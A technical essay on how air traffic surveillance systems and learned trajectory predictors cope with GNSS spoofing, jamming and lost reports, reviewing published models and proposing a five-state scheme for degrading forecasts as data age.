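Ground systems also depend on GPS, mainly for time. Some multilateration systems set their clocks by it, and some radars use it to timestamp each measurement. Radar can tolerate far more clock error than multilateration. A clock error of δt displaces a radar position by Vδt, the distance an aircraft at speed V flies in that time. In multilateration, an error of δt between two receivers changes the calculated difference in their distances to the aircraft by cδt, where c is the speed of light.

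| System | Clock error that causes a 500 m error | Time to reach it after losing GPS |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, aircraft at 480 knots | 2 seconds | 64 years |
| Multilateration | 1.7 microseconds | 28 minutes |

The last column assumes a clock that drifts by one part in a billion. A better clock would extend the time for multilateration, and the system could also synchronise its receivers by radio or cable. For radar, false GPS time is more dangerous than a loss of GPS time, which is almost harmless if the system switches to its own clock.

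CANSO reports that in August 2024, every target on one sector's screen at a control centre jumped back to an earlier position for about five seconds, and two targets at the boundary disappeared. Engineers found that spoofing had disrupted the clocks of three of the five radars. They disconnected the radars' satellite antennas, switched to internal clocks, and synchronised these manually with another time source on the ground.

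A tracker that settled disagreements by majority vote could have chosen the three affected radars over the two unaffected ones. Voting is useful only when the sources fail for different reasons, so the three radars that took their time from satellites should have counted as one source for any fault in satellite time.

Finding every such dependence is hard. IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026), a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, warns that interference is affecting aircraft and ground systems that nobody had recognised as dependent on satellite navigation. EASA asks service providers to assess how lost or false satellite time would affect their surveillance. Besides reviewing documents, providers could disconnect the satellite input on a test system and then feed the system false time.

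### Finding false positions and excluding them from the track

A tracker that combines sensors gives more weight to the accurate ones. In the simplest form,

fused position = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) / (w₁ + w₂), with w = 1/σ²,

where x₁ and x₂ are the positions from two sensors and σ is each sensor's standard error. Take ADS-B with an error of 50 metres and a secondary radar with an error of 220 metres, which is typical at a range of about 100 nautical miles. ADS-B gets 95 percent of the weight.

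Weighting ADS-B and radar by their accuracy works well during jamming if the tracker uses the broadcast quality values. If an aircraft's NACp shows that its error has grown to half a nautical mile at 95 percent certainty, the ADS-B share falls to about 18 percent and radar takes over smoothly. But if spoofing moves the position by 5 nautical miles and leaves the quality values high, the fused position moves by 4.75 nautical miles, because the tracker gives very little weight to the correct radar positions.

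The tracker therefore has to compare ADS-B with a track that contains no ADS-B data. In the example, the false report is 5 miles from the radar position but only a quarter of a mile from the fused one, because the fused track has followed the error. The difference between sound ADS-B and radar positions should have a standard deviation of

√(50² + 220²) ≈ 226 metres.

A threshold of five standard deviations is about 0.6 nautical miles. If spoofing makes a reported position drift from the true one at 20 knots, the error crosses this threshold in just under two minutes and reaches 5 nautical miles in 15 minutes. A radar also has fixed alignment errors, which engineers would have to remove first or allow for in the threshold.

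The published methods differ in what they can detect. EASA looks for pairs of positions that would require a physically impossible speed. This check easily finds a jump of 10 nautical miles in one second, which implies 36,000 knots. It would miss the 20-knot drift, because an airliner flying at 480 knots would appear to fly at a plausible 460 or 500. EASA uses the check to map interference, not to protect live tracks.

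Aireon's Independent Position Check compares the times at which several satellites receive the same ADS-B message, so it can detect a slow drift as well as a jump. According to CANSO, Aireon knows each satellite's position and timing to within hundreds of nanoseconds. A timing error of 300 nanoseconds corresponds to 90 metres, although the arrangement of the satellites can make the resulting position error several times larger. The method is physically sound, but CANSO gives no detection or false-alarm rates, which a control centre would need before letting the check exclude aircraft automatically.

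Aircraft may eventually warn of interference themselves, through a planned ADS-B message on interference status that EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) also describes. The message would help most with jamming, which receivers already detect, and less with spoofing that they fail to detect.

When a comparison fails, the tracker should stop using the aircraft's ADS-B position and velocity, because both normally come from the satellite receiver. It should then restart the track from the independent sensors, because if it only ignored new ADS-B data, the accumulated error would remain in the estimate until enough radar sweeps had corrected it. The tracker should use ADS-B again only after the data has matched radar for several sweeps, since a recovered NIC does not prove that the receiver has discarded the false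 signals.

After an area-wide alarm, it is better to tighten the threshold for nearby aircraft and keep testing each one separately than to exclude all ADS-B in the area. Excluding it all would be simpler, but would discard good positions from aircraft below the jammer's horizon.

### Why radar remains useful as a backup

CANSO ranks the exposure of surveillance systems by their dependence on satellites, from lowest where all data come from primary radar to highest where all positions come from satellite navigation. Not every centre needs primary radar, because jamming usually leaves the transponder working and secondary radar is then enough. Primary radar is needed when the transponder itself fails, as in France in 2023.

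The main objection to keeping radars is that they duplicate a newer system that updates more often and covers more airspace. Multilateration could provide the same protection if its clocks don't rely on satellites, and it may suit low-level or mountainous areas better. Neither option has to cover the whole country. New Zealand's backup rule covers only its main jet routes, where a sudden change to procedural separation would affect the most aircraft.

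The case for some independent coverage is strongest in busy airspace, because interference removes the positions of many aircraft at once. A controller may have a spare level for one aircraft but not enough room to move 20. In June 2019, US controllers had radar positions for the affected aircraft in flight, so they did not face this problem.

### What simultaneous losses do to predictions

A predictor that reads ADS-B directly can fail while the controller's display remains accurate. Over the Netherlands, such a predictor might have lost an aircraft at 18:08 and still been extrapolating its path at 18:27. At 480 knots, the aircraft would have flown 152 nautical miles in that time. A predictor that uses the fused track would still receive radar positions, though these arrive less often and give a poorer estimate of velocity in turns. It should widen the uncertainty range of its forecast accordingly,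 but need not withdraw the forecast.

Deleting reports from one aircraft at a time doesn't test how a predictor handles many aircraft losing their positions at once. If each of 50 aircraft is missing 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that ten or more are missing at once is less than one in ten billion, so a test based on random gaps would practically never include such a loss. A single jammer can cause one. Realistic tests should remove every aircraft above a jammer's radio horizon, or every aircraft with a particular receiver, at the same moment.

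Errors can also spread to aircraft whose own data are sound. Some prediction methods estimate the wind from the movements of nearby traffic, and false ground speeds would corrupt that estimate for every aircraft whose prediction uses it. If several spoofed aircraft appear at the same false position, a conflict detector that uses raw ADS-B may predict collisions between them when they are far apart, or between them and aircraft actually there.

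Interference affects how aircraft fly as well as how accurately the ground can track them. The arrivals at Schiphol could not complete their approaches as planned, so a forecast that assumed the published RNP path might have been wrong even with perfect radar data. Spoofing can also trigger false terrain warnings. In June 2024, an aircraft in the region that CANSO studied responded to one by climbing without clearance from flight level 370 to 374, with opposite-direction traffic at 380. In another case, an aircraft climbed at 4,700 feet per minute, fast enough to lose 1,000 feet of separation in 13 seconds. Controllers noticed the climb from level 370 because they could see the aircraft's pressure altitude, which spoofing had not affected. A predictor should therefore keep using fresh pressure altitude when it rejects the horizontal position, and allow for larger vertical deviations while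 spoofing continues.

If traffic-flow forecasting software drops every aircraft without a current ADS-B position, it will undercount traffic, and a sector full of jammed aircraft will appear to be emptying. Traffic managers might then send more flights into the sector while its controllers are giving headings to crews who cannot navigate without help. The forecast should keep counting those aircraft, using radar or their last confirmed position and flight plan, and show how many have no current measurement.

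## How learned trajectory predictors handle missing reports

A learned predictor calculates a forecast from a list of numbers in a fixed order, such as an aircraft's last 40 positions. When the aircraft's reports stop, some of those numbers are missing. The software must then fill in the missing values, mark them as missing, or use a model that can work without them. This choice affects whether the forecast becomes less certain as the data age or stays precise even when the aircraft has left the predicted path.

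### From a window of reports to a forecast

Models that predict individual flights usually take a window of recent reports, each with a position, an altitude and a velocity. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's forecasts come close to what the recorded aircraft did next.

The simplest models output one path. If they are trained to minimise squared error, that path approaches the average of the possible future paths. Where half the aircraft turn left and half continue straight, the average is a path between the two routes that no aircraft flies.

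Other models output a distribution of paths. *FlowATC* (Petit, Torun and colleagues, 2026) describes one for low-altitude traffic around San Francisco. The model takes 43 reports, which span about 128 seconds on average, and forecasts the aircraft's state at the next 43 reporting times. It starts with random numbers in place of the future path, and a neural network turns them into a plausible path in 20 steps. Different random numbers give a different path. If 15 of 50 paths turn left, the estimated probability of a left turn is 30 percent.

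A single path from the smallest version was 1,314 metres from the real one on average, hardly better than the 1,344 metres of straight-line extrapolation. The closest of 20 paths was 391 metres away. Nobody can pick out the closest path in advance, so the 391-metre figure measures how well the paths cover the real outcome, not how accurate a controller's forecast would be.

The table shows three ways to treat a gap. The aircraft flies straight at 450 knots and should report every 4 seconds, but its last report arrives at 8 seconds.

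| Time | True distance flown | Forward filling | Straight-line extrapolation | Mask | Age of last report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 1.0 NM | 1.0 NM | 1.0 NM | 1 | 0 s |
| 12 s | 1.5 NM | 1.0 NM | 1.5 NM | 0 | 4 s |
| 16 s | 2.0 NM | 1.0 NM | 2.0 NM | 0 | 8 s |
| 20 s | 2.5 NM | 1.0 NM | 2.5 NM | 0 | 12 s |

Forward filling repeats the last value, so after 12 seconds it misplaces the aircraft by 1.5 nautical miles. It also makes the input inconsistent, because the repeated positions describe a stationary aircraft while the repeated speed is still 450 knots. Extrapolation gives the right position here only because the aircraft flies straight. Both methods impute values, and without further information the model cannot distinguish an imputed value from a measured one. A mask provides that information by marking each value as present (1) or missing (0).

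### Forward filling in a traffic-flow model

*Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AeroSense, which forecasts how many aircraft will appear in each of two regions around an international airport during the next 15 minutes. It uses one snapshot of the traffic and no history. It describes each aircraft with 18 values, including position, speed, the altitude its crew has selected and its distance from each region's boundary.

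The data came from the local air traffic control authority, which combines secondary radar and ADS-B into one record every 4 seconds. Between March and October 2025, 0.0381 percent of the values were missing. Of these, 90.83 percent were single misses, 8.42 percent belonged to runs of two and 0.75 percent to runs of three. The longest gap therefore lasted 12 seconds. Wang and colleagues replaced each missing value with the last valid one.

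Forward filling was reasonable for predicting whether an aircraft would enter a region within 15 minutes, because an aircraft can fly more than 100 nautical miles in that time and an error of 1.5 nautical miles rarely changes the result. It is much less suitable for conflict detection, where the same error is half of a 3-mile separation minimum. Extrapolating from the recorded speed and heading would take almost no computation and usually be more accurate. Even in the earlier example of a sudden turn, the error after 12 seconds would be only about 0.2 nautical miles.

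The larger limitation is that the training data contain no runs of more than three missing values, and runs of three account for about three in a million values. AeroSense therefore had no examples from which to learn what happens to traffic after a loss of one minute or twenty. The record is so complete partly because it combines two sensors, and one can supply data when the other does not. The tracker may also have coasted through some losses before the data were recorded, in which case those losses would not appear as missing values.

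Adding recordings of long losses to the training data would not be enough, because the correct answers come from the same tracks as the inputs. An aircraft that disappeared for 20 minutes could be missing from both the snapshot and the count that the model should predict, so training would reward a forecast that left it out. Designers can avoid this by deleting reports from complete tracks and keeping the true count.

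### When whole aircraft are missing

Wang and colleagues did part of this in a separate test by removing 5, 10, 20 or 30 percent of the aircraft from the 22,490 test snapshots without retraining the model. The errors grew as more aircraft were removed, but more slowly than those of two other models that also work from sets of aircraft. Removing aircraft inside the two regions increased the errors more than removing aircraft outside them. Wang and colleagues describe this as a controlled stress test, not a simulation of particular surveillance failures. Removing aircraft at random would not represent jamming, for example.

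AeroSense is likely to undercount when aircraft are missing from the snapshot, because it converts each aircraft into a list of numbers and adds the lists together, and a missing aircraft adds nothing to the sum. Summing lets the forecast depend on how many aircraft there are. When Wang and colleagues replaced the sum with an average, the mean error in the busier region rose from 1.4 to 3.9 aircraft.

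This matters most for warnings. In a trial on 4 June 2026, AeroSense issued a high-traffic warning for the busier region when its forecast exceeded 50 aircraft. Suppose 60 aircraft were on their way and 20 percent of them were missing from the input. If the forecast fell in proportion, it would be 48, and AeroSense would not issue a warning. Even with normal data, the model missed 21 percent of the high-traffic periods in that region and 35 percent in the quieter one.

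AeroSense uses masks so that it can process snapshots of different sizes together. The software pads the smaller snapshots with empty rows, and the mask makes the network ignore those rows. The mask does not indicate whether an aircraft that should be in a snapshot is missing.

Wang and colleagues present the lack of history as an advantage, because the software has no past sequence to repair when data arrive late. But a snapshot doesn't show whether an aircraft was present a minute earlier, so a separate program would have to compare successive snapshots to count the aircraft that disappeared in flight. AeroSense only supplements surveillance displays and flight plans, and qualified staff make the decisions. If they check those other sources, an undercount does less harm.

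The FAA's SMART, in limited use since September 2026, also helps plan traffic flows and does not separate aircraft. An error in such a tool is more likely to overload a sector or delay flights than to direct two aircraft toward each other. Its accuracy on days with complete data would not show how it behaves when a feed stops. To judge that, an outside reviewer would need to know whether SMART keeps counting aircraft after their reports stop, how old it lets their data become, and whether its users can see that age.

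### Reconstructing a gap after the flight

Many published methods for missing reports fill gaps in recorded flights. Shafiei Nia and MacKenzie (2026) needed complete flights to estimate emissions in *3-D Emissions Mapping and Social Cost Estimation for US Domestic Aviation*. They used 20,134 flights from January 2025 that used Seattle, Los Angeles or San Francisco, recorded by the OpenSky Network of ADS-B receivers. Of these flights, 53.4 percent had a gap longer than 36 seconds, and those with such gaps were missing an average of 13.5 percent of their data. A model developed on fused data like AeroSense's would encounter far more and far longer gaps in a feed like this one.

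Their method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds it. They trained it on 27,500 complete flights from a separate collection. In most training examples, they removed scattered points or one continuous block and trained the network to restore the original. They also penalised physically inconsistent reconstructions, such as those with an altitude change that did not match the vertical rate.

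In the main test, each flight had one artificial gap of 5 to 20 percent of its length, which is 6 to 24 minutes of a two-hour flight. The baseline was a cubic spline, a smooth curve through the known points on both sides of the gap.

| Average error | Autoencoder | Cubic spline |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 58 km (31 NM) | 34 km (18 NM) |
| Ground speed | 12 m/s | 3.4 m/s |
| Altitude | 311 m (1,020 ft) | 929 m (3,050 ft) |
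| Vertical rate | 12 m/s | 1,198 m/s |

The autoencoder scored better overall, but the spline was more accurate on position and ground speed. The spline's vertical-rate error averaged more than three times the speed of sound, which must be due to a few wildly wrong curves. Its altitude errors also varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 15 kilometres. Training had penalised the autoencoder for impossible altitudes, but nothing constrained the spline, so a spline with basic limits on altitude and climb rate would have been a fairer comparison.

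Which method estimates position better depends on the length of the gap. With 5 percent of the flight missing, the autoencoder's average error was 44 kilometres and the spline's was 13. At 30 percent the errors were almost equal, and at 50 percent the autoencoder's was smaller, at 189 kilometres compared with 225. Such errors may be tolerable in a regional emissions map, where the altitude profile matters more, but they are far too large for separating aircraft, since even 13 kilometres is about 7 nautical miles.

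These figures also come from reconstruction, which is easier than live prediction because it uses reports from after the gap. In the earlier random-acceleration model of a coasting tracker, a live predictor's position variance reaches qT³/3 at the end of a gap of length T.

If the position and velocity are known exactly at both ends, the variance at time t within the gap is

qt³(T − t)³ / (3T³).

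The variance between the two ends of the gap is largest in the middle, where it equals qT³/192. The live variance at the end of the gap is 64 times as large. With q at 1 m²/s³ and a gap of 60 seconds, the standard deviation is 34 metres in the middle and 268 metres for the live estimate at the end. Under this model the best estimate between the two ends is a cubic curve, which helps explain why the spline did well on position.

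Researchers can accidentally mix up the two problems. If they fill every gap by interpolation and then cut the flights into windows for testing a predictor, some windows may end inside a former gap. The last points in those windows were calculated partly from the first report after the gap, which a live system would not have, so the test would overstate how well the predictor handles a loss. Researchers can avoid this by cutting the windows first and filling each one using only the reports it contains.

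In *Review of ADS-B Data Usage with the Focus on Data Cleaning*, Ren, Zhong and colleagues studied how much the effect of missing data depends on the model. They tested three types of autoencoder on recordings from four airports. One processed all the points of a flight together, and the other two were recurrent networks, which process the points in sequence. Ren and colleagues added random noise, slow drift, sudden spikes or missing data to the flights and measured how well each network reconstructed the flights.

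Spikes did the least harm in every combination of network and airport. The relative effect of missing data, random noise and drift depended mainly on the airport and less on the type of network, so a provider can't assume a method that tolerated gaps at one airport will tolerate them at another. The test measured reconstruction, so it doesn't show how far a live forecast would drift after the last report. Ren and colleagues also warn that interpolation can hide small movements and that removing outliers can discard rare events that really happened. For example, a cleaning program might remove a real sudden descent as an error.

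### Inputs that carry the age of the data

A mask works better together with the time since the last report. One common design for recurrent networks combines them in a formula for each input:

input = m × x + (1 − m) × [γ × x_last + (1 − γ) × x_mean].

Here m is the mask, x the current measurement, x_last the last one received and x_mean an average from the training data. The model uses a new measurement unchanged. The weight γ starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as x_last ages, so the value used for a missing measurement moves gradually from x_last towards x_mean.

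This formula needs care with aircraft because moving a lost aircraft towards the average position of all flights, which near San Francisco is somewhere over the Bay, would make no sense. It is safer to extrapolate the position and give the network the age of the last report as a separate input, so that it can learn how the uncertainty grows. When reports stop, the masks for new reports become 0 and the age keeps rising. The network can handle this well only if its training included ages that long, with the gap at the recent end of the window, because gaps in the middle mostly train it to interpolate.

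A continuous-time model treats the age differently. It summarises the flight in a hidden state h, a list of numbers that changes between reports according to a learned equation,

dh/dt = f(h).

Each new report corrects the hidden state h. If none arrives, the software keeps solving the equation, so it handles a 7-second gap the same way as a 4-second one. The model gives a widening range of positions only if its designers added an output for uncertainty and trained it on long gaps, because the equation only describes how h evolves. Otherwise the model extrapolates without new data, as a coasting tracker does, but along a more complicated curve.

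FlowATC uses the actual report times, although it is not a continuous-time model of this kind. Many predictors require equally spaced inputs, so their designers first resample the reports to a regular grid, which imputes values between them. Petit and colleagues instead give the model the time of each report, measured from the start of the window, and the time of each future position they want. In their data, the interval between reports averaged 3.0 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2.4 seconds. They started a new flight segment after any gap of more than 120 seconds, so the model never trained on a window containing such a gap.

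If reports stop, FlowATC can keep its last 43 real reports and calculate positions for later times. Suppose that one minute after the last report, a controller needs a position two minutes ahead. FlowATC must then predict the position 180 seconds after that report. This is outside the usual training range, since most training windows ended between 95 and 165 seconds after the last observed report. If the software instead treated the last report as current, the forecast would be a minute late, an error of 4.2 nautical miles for an aircraft at 250 knots.

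Petit and colleagues also tested the model with less history by replacing the oldest reports in the window with copies of the earliest one they kept. The error rose by less than 5 percent when 21 real reports remained, but increased sharply below about 15 and reached 2.6 times its normal value with only two. The copies filled the old end of the window, whereas forward filling fills the new end, so the test does not show what happens when the newest reports are missing. It is more useful for judging recovery. At 3 seconds per report, a predictor that restarts after a loss would need about a minute of new data to regain most of its accuracy. Petit and colleagues consider the measured errors an upper limit, because the model never trained on repeated points.

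Slower feeds reduced accuracy less when the model had trained on them. The closest of 20 predicted paths was on average 4.9 percent less accurate with one report about every 5 seconds, and 44 percent less accurate with one every 20 seconds. Petit and colleagues trained a separate model for each rate, so their results apply to a receiver that is always slow, not to a model that suddenly gets one report where it used to get eight.

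### Updating a forecast with each radar return

Bayesian updating starts with a range of possible behaviours and gives more weight to those that fit each new measurement. Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti (2026), in *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace*, used it to forecast climbs and descents from UK radar data. Their model replaces the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), EUROCONTROL's physics-based model of aircraft performance, with a simpler equation that runs five to eight times as fast:

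x(next) = Φ_A x + Φ_B.

Here x contains the aircraft's altitude and true airspeed, and one step covers the 6 seconds between radar returns. The matrix Φ_A and the vector Φ_B describe one way of climbing or descending, which the researchers fitted to a recorded flight. Their method, a particle filter, runs up to 400 of these descriptions, called particles, side by side. It works in a cycle:

1. Each particle moves its altitude and airspeed forward by 6 seconds.
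2. The filter compares the results with the new radar return and gives each particle a weight. If the assumed altitude error were 100 feet, a particle 300 feet from the measurement would get about one ninetieth of the weight of an exact match.
3. If too few particles carry most of the weight, the filter draws a new set, in which the successful ones appear more often.
4. The particles run ahead to the target level, and the spread of their arrival times gives a range for the forecast.

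On six days of test data, the average error in the time to the top of a climb was 5.2 seconds, compared with 9.7 for a simple Kalman filter. For descents it was 6.6 seconds, compared with 18.6. Pepper and colleagues describe the second result as a 64.7 percent improvement on the best alternative, but BADA restarted from each new altitude had an error of 9.9 seconds, which reduces the improvement to about 34 percent.

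The same test gives an idea of how much fresh data help. When BADA forecast each climb only once, at the first radar return, the average error was 96 seconds. Restarting the forecast at every return reduced the error to 13 seconds. Part of this reduction comes from later forecasts covering less of the climb, so the figures do not measure the effect of losing data halfway up.

If radar returns stop, the filter can only repeat the first step, and the particles spread apart because their climb rates differ. Two particles climbing at 1,800 and 2,200 feet per minute are 400 feet apart after one minute and 2,000 feet apart after five. This spread is useful, but it covers only the behaviours that the particles already represent. If the last returns had left only particles with very similar climb rates, the spread would stay narrow even if the aircraft levelled off.

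The filter also depends on radar to detect sudden changes in how an aircraft climbs. It restarts with a fresh set of particles when its estimated airspeed differs from the observed one by more than 5 knots, but it cannot make this comparison without an observation. The software should therefore restore a wider set of particles when the data become old.

The software must also take one step for every 6 seconds that pass. If it took only a single 6-second step after missing one return, an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute would appear 200 feet too low. The published algorithm stops once the estimated altitude reaches the target level, which could happen through prediction alone during a loss of data. The software should not record this as a level-off, because a calculated altitude could then be mistaken for a measured one, as the planned level was in Brazil.

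*Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* (Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas, 2026) describes a method that depends less on live reports. Its models use 14 features, such as the airline, the origin airport and the forecast wind and temperature, to predict plausible ranges of thrust and airspeed. BADA turns samples from these ranges into complete climbs. For ten aircraft types, this improved the forecasts by about 20 percent on average over a model that ignored such information.

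The range of climbs does not depend on a steady stream of radar returns, so it can remain available after reports stop. Only the starting altitude becomes stale. This kind of model is therefore a plausible fallback for a climbing aircraft. However, the researchers reject every simulated climb that falls below 500 feet per minute, the legal minimum in UK airspace, so no sample would include an aircraft that levels off. A crew dealing with an electrical failure might do that.

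### Whether the stated uncertainty holds during a loss

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. For example, a region given a 95 percent probability of containing the aircraft should contain it in about 95 of 100 cases. The table shows how far the developers of the live models tested this.

| Model | Stated uncertainty | Relevant test |
|---|---|---|
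| AeroSense | None; it gives a single count | Accuracy with up to 30 percent of aircraft removed |
| FlowATC | Spread of sampled paths | Probability given to the true position up to 360 s after the last report |
| Pepper and colleagues' particle filter | Spread of the particles | Accuracy of the average forecast; calibration left for later work |
| Hodgkin and colleagues' climb model | Spread of 500 simulated climbs | Quality of the spread on unbroken runs of radar returns |

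FlowATC comes closest to testing a real loss of reports. Petit and colleagues withheld the later reports and compared the model's sampled paths with where each aircraft actually went. They scored the model by the negative logarithm of the probability density it gave the true position, so a lower score is better. From about 150 seconds onwards, the score stayed near 20 although the position errors kept growing. This suggests that the sampled paths spread out roughly as fast as they should.

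A conditional variational autoencoder, an older type of generative model, reached a score of about 60 after 360 seconds. The difference of 40 corresponds to a density about 10¹⁷ times lower, so this model assigned almost no probability to the true position. Beyond about 200 seconds, however, a single path from it was closer to the truth on average than a single path from FlowATC. A buyer who compared only average errors would therefore choose the autoencoder, even though its output gives less warning of when it may be wrong.

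In FlowATC's results, the version with 20.7 million parameters was more accurate than the one with 1.5 million, but it assigned a lower probability density to the aircraft's true position at the end of the normal forecast. Halving the report rate reduced the larger version's accuracy by only 4.9 percent but cut the density at the true position to about one seventh. Missing reports can therefore make a model's stated uncertainty less reliable even when its average error grows only slightly.

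Even this test covers only part of the problem, because the aircraft had complete histories up to the last report and the comparison excluded the 15 percent of windows that had no continuing track at 360 seconds. Petit and colleagues also measured how often the directions aircraft took at 28 points where routes divide fell within the predicted ranges, but again with full histories. The largest model's 80 percent range held 81 percent of the outcomes. Its 95 percent range held 92 percent, so outcomes fell outside it about 60 percent more often than they should have.

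A direct test would hide the newest reports of recorded flights for 10, 30, 60 and 120 seconds, run the predictor exactly as it would run live, and count how often the true position fell within the stated region. The tester should count turning aircraft separately. Suppose 90 percent of aircraft fly straight and the region contains 99 percent of them, while it contains only 60 percent of those that turn. The overall figure is

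0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%,

which looks almost perfect although the region misses four in ten turning aircraft. If the region is too small at some gap length, the developers can enlarge it until it contains the right share on one set of flights, then check the result on another.

Testers choose when to hide reports, whereas real losses can be connected with what the aircraft is doing, such as banking or diverting after an electrical failure. Flights with complete recordings contain few such cases, so a region that passes the test on ordinary flights may be too small for flights whose reports are actually lost. Developers should also test it on documented failures for which primary radar or the aircraft's own recorder supplies the true path.

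## A degradation scheme for a predictor that loses one aircraft

A predictor's uncertainty estimate may be wrong during a real loss of reports, so the ground system also needs fixed rules based on the age, source and consistency of the data rather than on the predictor's output. The scheme proposed below combines the standards, investigations and published methods described so far, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

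### Five states

The software gives each aircraft one of five states. The example assumes an update every 6 seconds, the interval recommended in Europe for 5-mile separation.

| State | Enter when | Leave when |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The latest update arrived on time and passed its checks | An update is missing |
| Coasting | No source has supplied a position for 6 s | A position arrives close to the predicted one (to current), or the fourth update in a row is missing (to lost) |
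| Alternative source | The main source has stopped, but an independent one still supplies positions | The main source returns (to recovering), or the alternative stops too (to coasting) |
| Lost | 24 s have passed since the last valid measurement | A measured position arrives that matches the flight's identity (to recovering) |
| Recovering | Positions return after a loss, or after a switch to another source | Five updates in a row agree with one another and with any other source (to current), or the updates stop again (to the earlier state) |

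An update that fails a quality or consistency check counts as missing. A position's age is counted from when it was measured, so neither a new message nor a new prediction resets it. If a check shows that earlier reports were also false, the age is counted from the last position that passed an independent check. An aircraft like the Boeing 787 over Gander could then go straight from current to lost.

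The software applies the scheme separately to position and pressure altitude. Jamming removes the position and leaves the altitude, while a failed transponder under primary radar coverage does the opposite.

The European message format for tracks already has a flag for coasting and separate flags for outdated primary and secondary radar data, but each system sets its own thresholds. A predictor should receive the actual age of the data, because a position that is too old for a conflict alert may still be useful in a ten-minute forecast.

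The rules do not all have equally strong support.

| Rule | Basis | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Coast for three missed updates before declaring a loss | Typical practice; EUROCONTROL also allows some coasting first | Published practice |
| Treat a position as too old after 10 s and an altitude after 16 s | European surveillance specification | Standard, though written for measuring performance, not for live use |
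| Count age from the last measurement | Boeing 787s and MH370 | Investigation |
| Never put a planned level in the field for a measured or cleared one | Brazil, 2006 | Investigation |
| Give a distinct warning for a flight still on the frequency, which one click cannot remove | France, 2023 | Investigation |
| Allow for a turn at 25 degrees of bank | Equations of a level turn | Physics, with a judgement about the bank angle |
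| Require five good updates before normal use | Calculation below | Judgement |
| Let an unmonitored forecast add a conflict but not remove one | Consistent with the Brazilian accident | Judgement |

### What a long forecast loses when reports stop

Old data add surprisingly little ordinary error to a long forecast. Kandoria, Kim and Samyal (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards*, cite a model by Paielli and Erzberger in which uncertainty along the route grows by 0.25 nautical miles per minute. Suppose that two aircraft will cross 10 minutes after one of them sends its last report. With fresh reports, the uncertainty in that aircraft's position at the crossing, calculated t minutes after the last report, would be

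0.25 × (10 − t) nautical miles.

Without them, it stays at 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 nautical miles, because the time between the last measurement and the crossing does not change.

| Time since last report | Time to crossing | Uncertainty with fresh reports | Uncertainty without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 min | 2.50 NM | 2.50 NM |
| 30 s | 9.5 min | 2.38 NM | 2.50 NM |
| 1 min | 9 min | 2.25 NM | 2.50 NM |
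| 3 min | 7 min | 1.75 NM | 2.50 NM |
| 8 min | 2 min | 0.50 NM | 2.50 NM |

Once the reports stop, the forecast no longer improves as the crossing approaches, but it doesn't get worse. After one minute the difference is only a quarter of a mile. Kandoria and colleagues point out that letting the error grow without limit is unsuitable for long flights, partly because flight management systems correct their arrival times, but it is a reasonable approximation over ten minutes.

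These figures assume that the aircraft keeps to its route and level, which conformance monitoring normally checks. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ10-02a* (2019), a safety assessment of European conflict-detection tools, requires this monitoring to indicate deviations in route, vertical rate, cleared level and speed. When reports stop, the monitoring ends even though the forecast continues.

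A simple model shows how quickly this matters. Let λ be the rate of unexpected deviations, and let δ be the time that conformance monitoring takes to reveal one. With monitoring, the chance that the aircraft has deviated without the controller knowing is about λδ. Without it, the chance after time t is about λt. The ratio is

t / δ,

whatever the value of λ. If monitoring takes 20 seconds to reveal a deviation, an unseen one is 9 times as likely after 3 minutes without reports, and 30 times after 10. The true ratio may be higher, because an electrical fault that silences a transponder can also make a crew divert.

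Such a deviation would be far larger than the ordinary error. Three minutes after a 30-degree turn at 450 knots, an aircraft is about 11 nautical miles off its route. If it descends at 1,500 feet per minute, it loses 4,500 feet in those three minutes and passes through four levels that other aircraft may be using. The forecast would still show the original conflict, which might no longer exist, and would miss the new ones.

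Other protection disappears at the same time. If the planning tool misleads a controller, the SESAR Joint Undertaking expects the tactical conflict tool and perhaps deviation monitoring to reveal the error. It therefore accepts a fairly high frequency for this hazard. It divides the tolerable frequency for the severity class by the maximum number of hazards in that class and by a further factor of 2:

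10⁻² / (30 × 2) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour.

The limit for a tactical tool that makes a controller miss a conflict is

10⁻⁴ / (25 × 2) = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour,

about 80 times as strict. For an aircraft without a current track, neither the tactical tool nor the deviation monitoring works normally. A planning forecast for that aircraft has lost the protection that justified the looser limit.

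### Widening, marking and withdrawing forecasts

Widening suits short forecasts and short gaps. While an aircraft is coasting, the short-term conflict alert adds a margin in case the aircraft began a turn at 25 degrees of bank just after its last report. The margin grows with the square of the data's age and reaches 0.7 nautical miles after 24 seconds. By 60 seconds the alert would cover so much airspace that most of its warnings would be false. The software therefore stops the alert for that aircraft when its state changes to lost, and shows the controller that the alert has stopped.

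For the long forecast, the software keeps the usual range around the route. A region that covered every possible turn would soon be too large to be useful. After 3 minutes at 450 knots, it would be a circle with a radius of 22.5 nautical miles. The software marks the forecast with the time and source of the last measurement and the words "not monitored". If the forecast goes to another centre, these details go with it.

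Once the aircraft is lost, its forecast may add a conflict to the controller's list but must not remove one. Wrongly removing a conflict is much more dangerous than giving an unnecessary warning, because it may leave two aircraft at the same level, as in Brazil, whereas the warning may lead a controller to move an aircraft that could have stayed where it was. The software therefore withdraws every result that depends on the lost aircraft being safely clear of another. It stops confirming the safety of proposed clearances near the aircraft earlier, at 10 seconds, when the aircraft's position becomes too old under the European specification.

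The software withdraws the whole route forecast when evidence contradicts it, such as a crew report of a different heading, a primary radar echo away from the route, or a failure to make contact at a reporting point. The controller then needs a new forecast from the latest report, or a last known position for a search. The SESAR Joint Undertaking sets a similar rule for storms. When aircraft leave their planned routes to avoid clouds, controllers must be able to switch off the planning tool, or the tool must at least identify the deviating aircraft.

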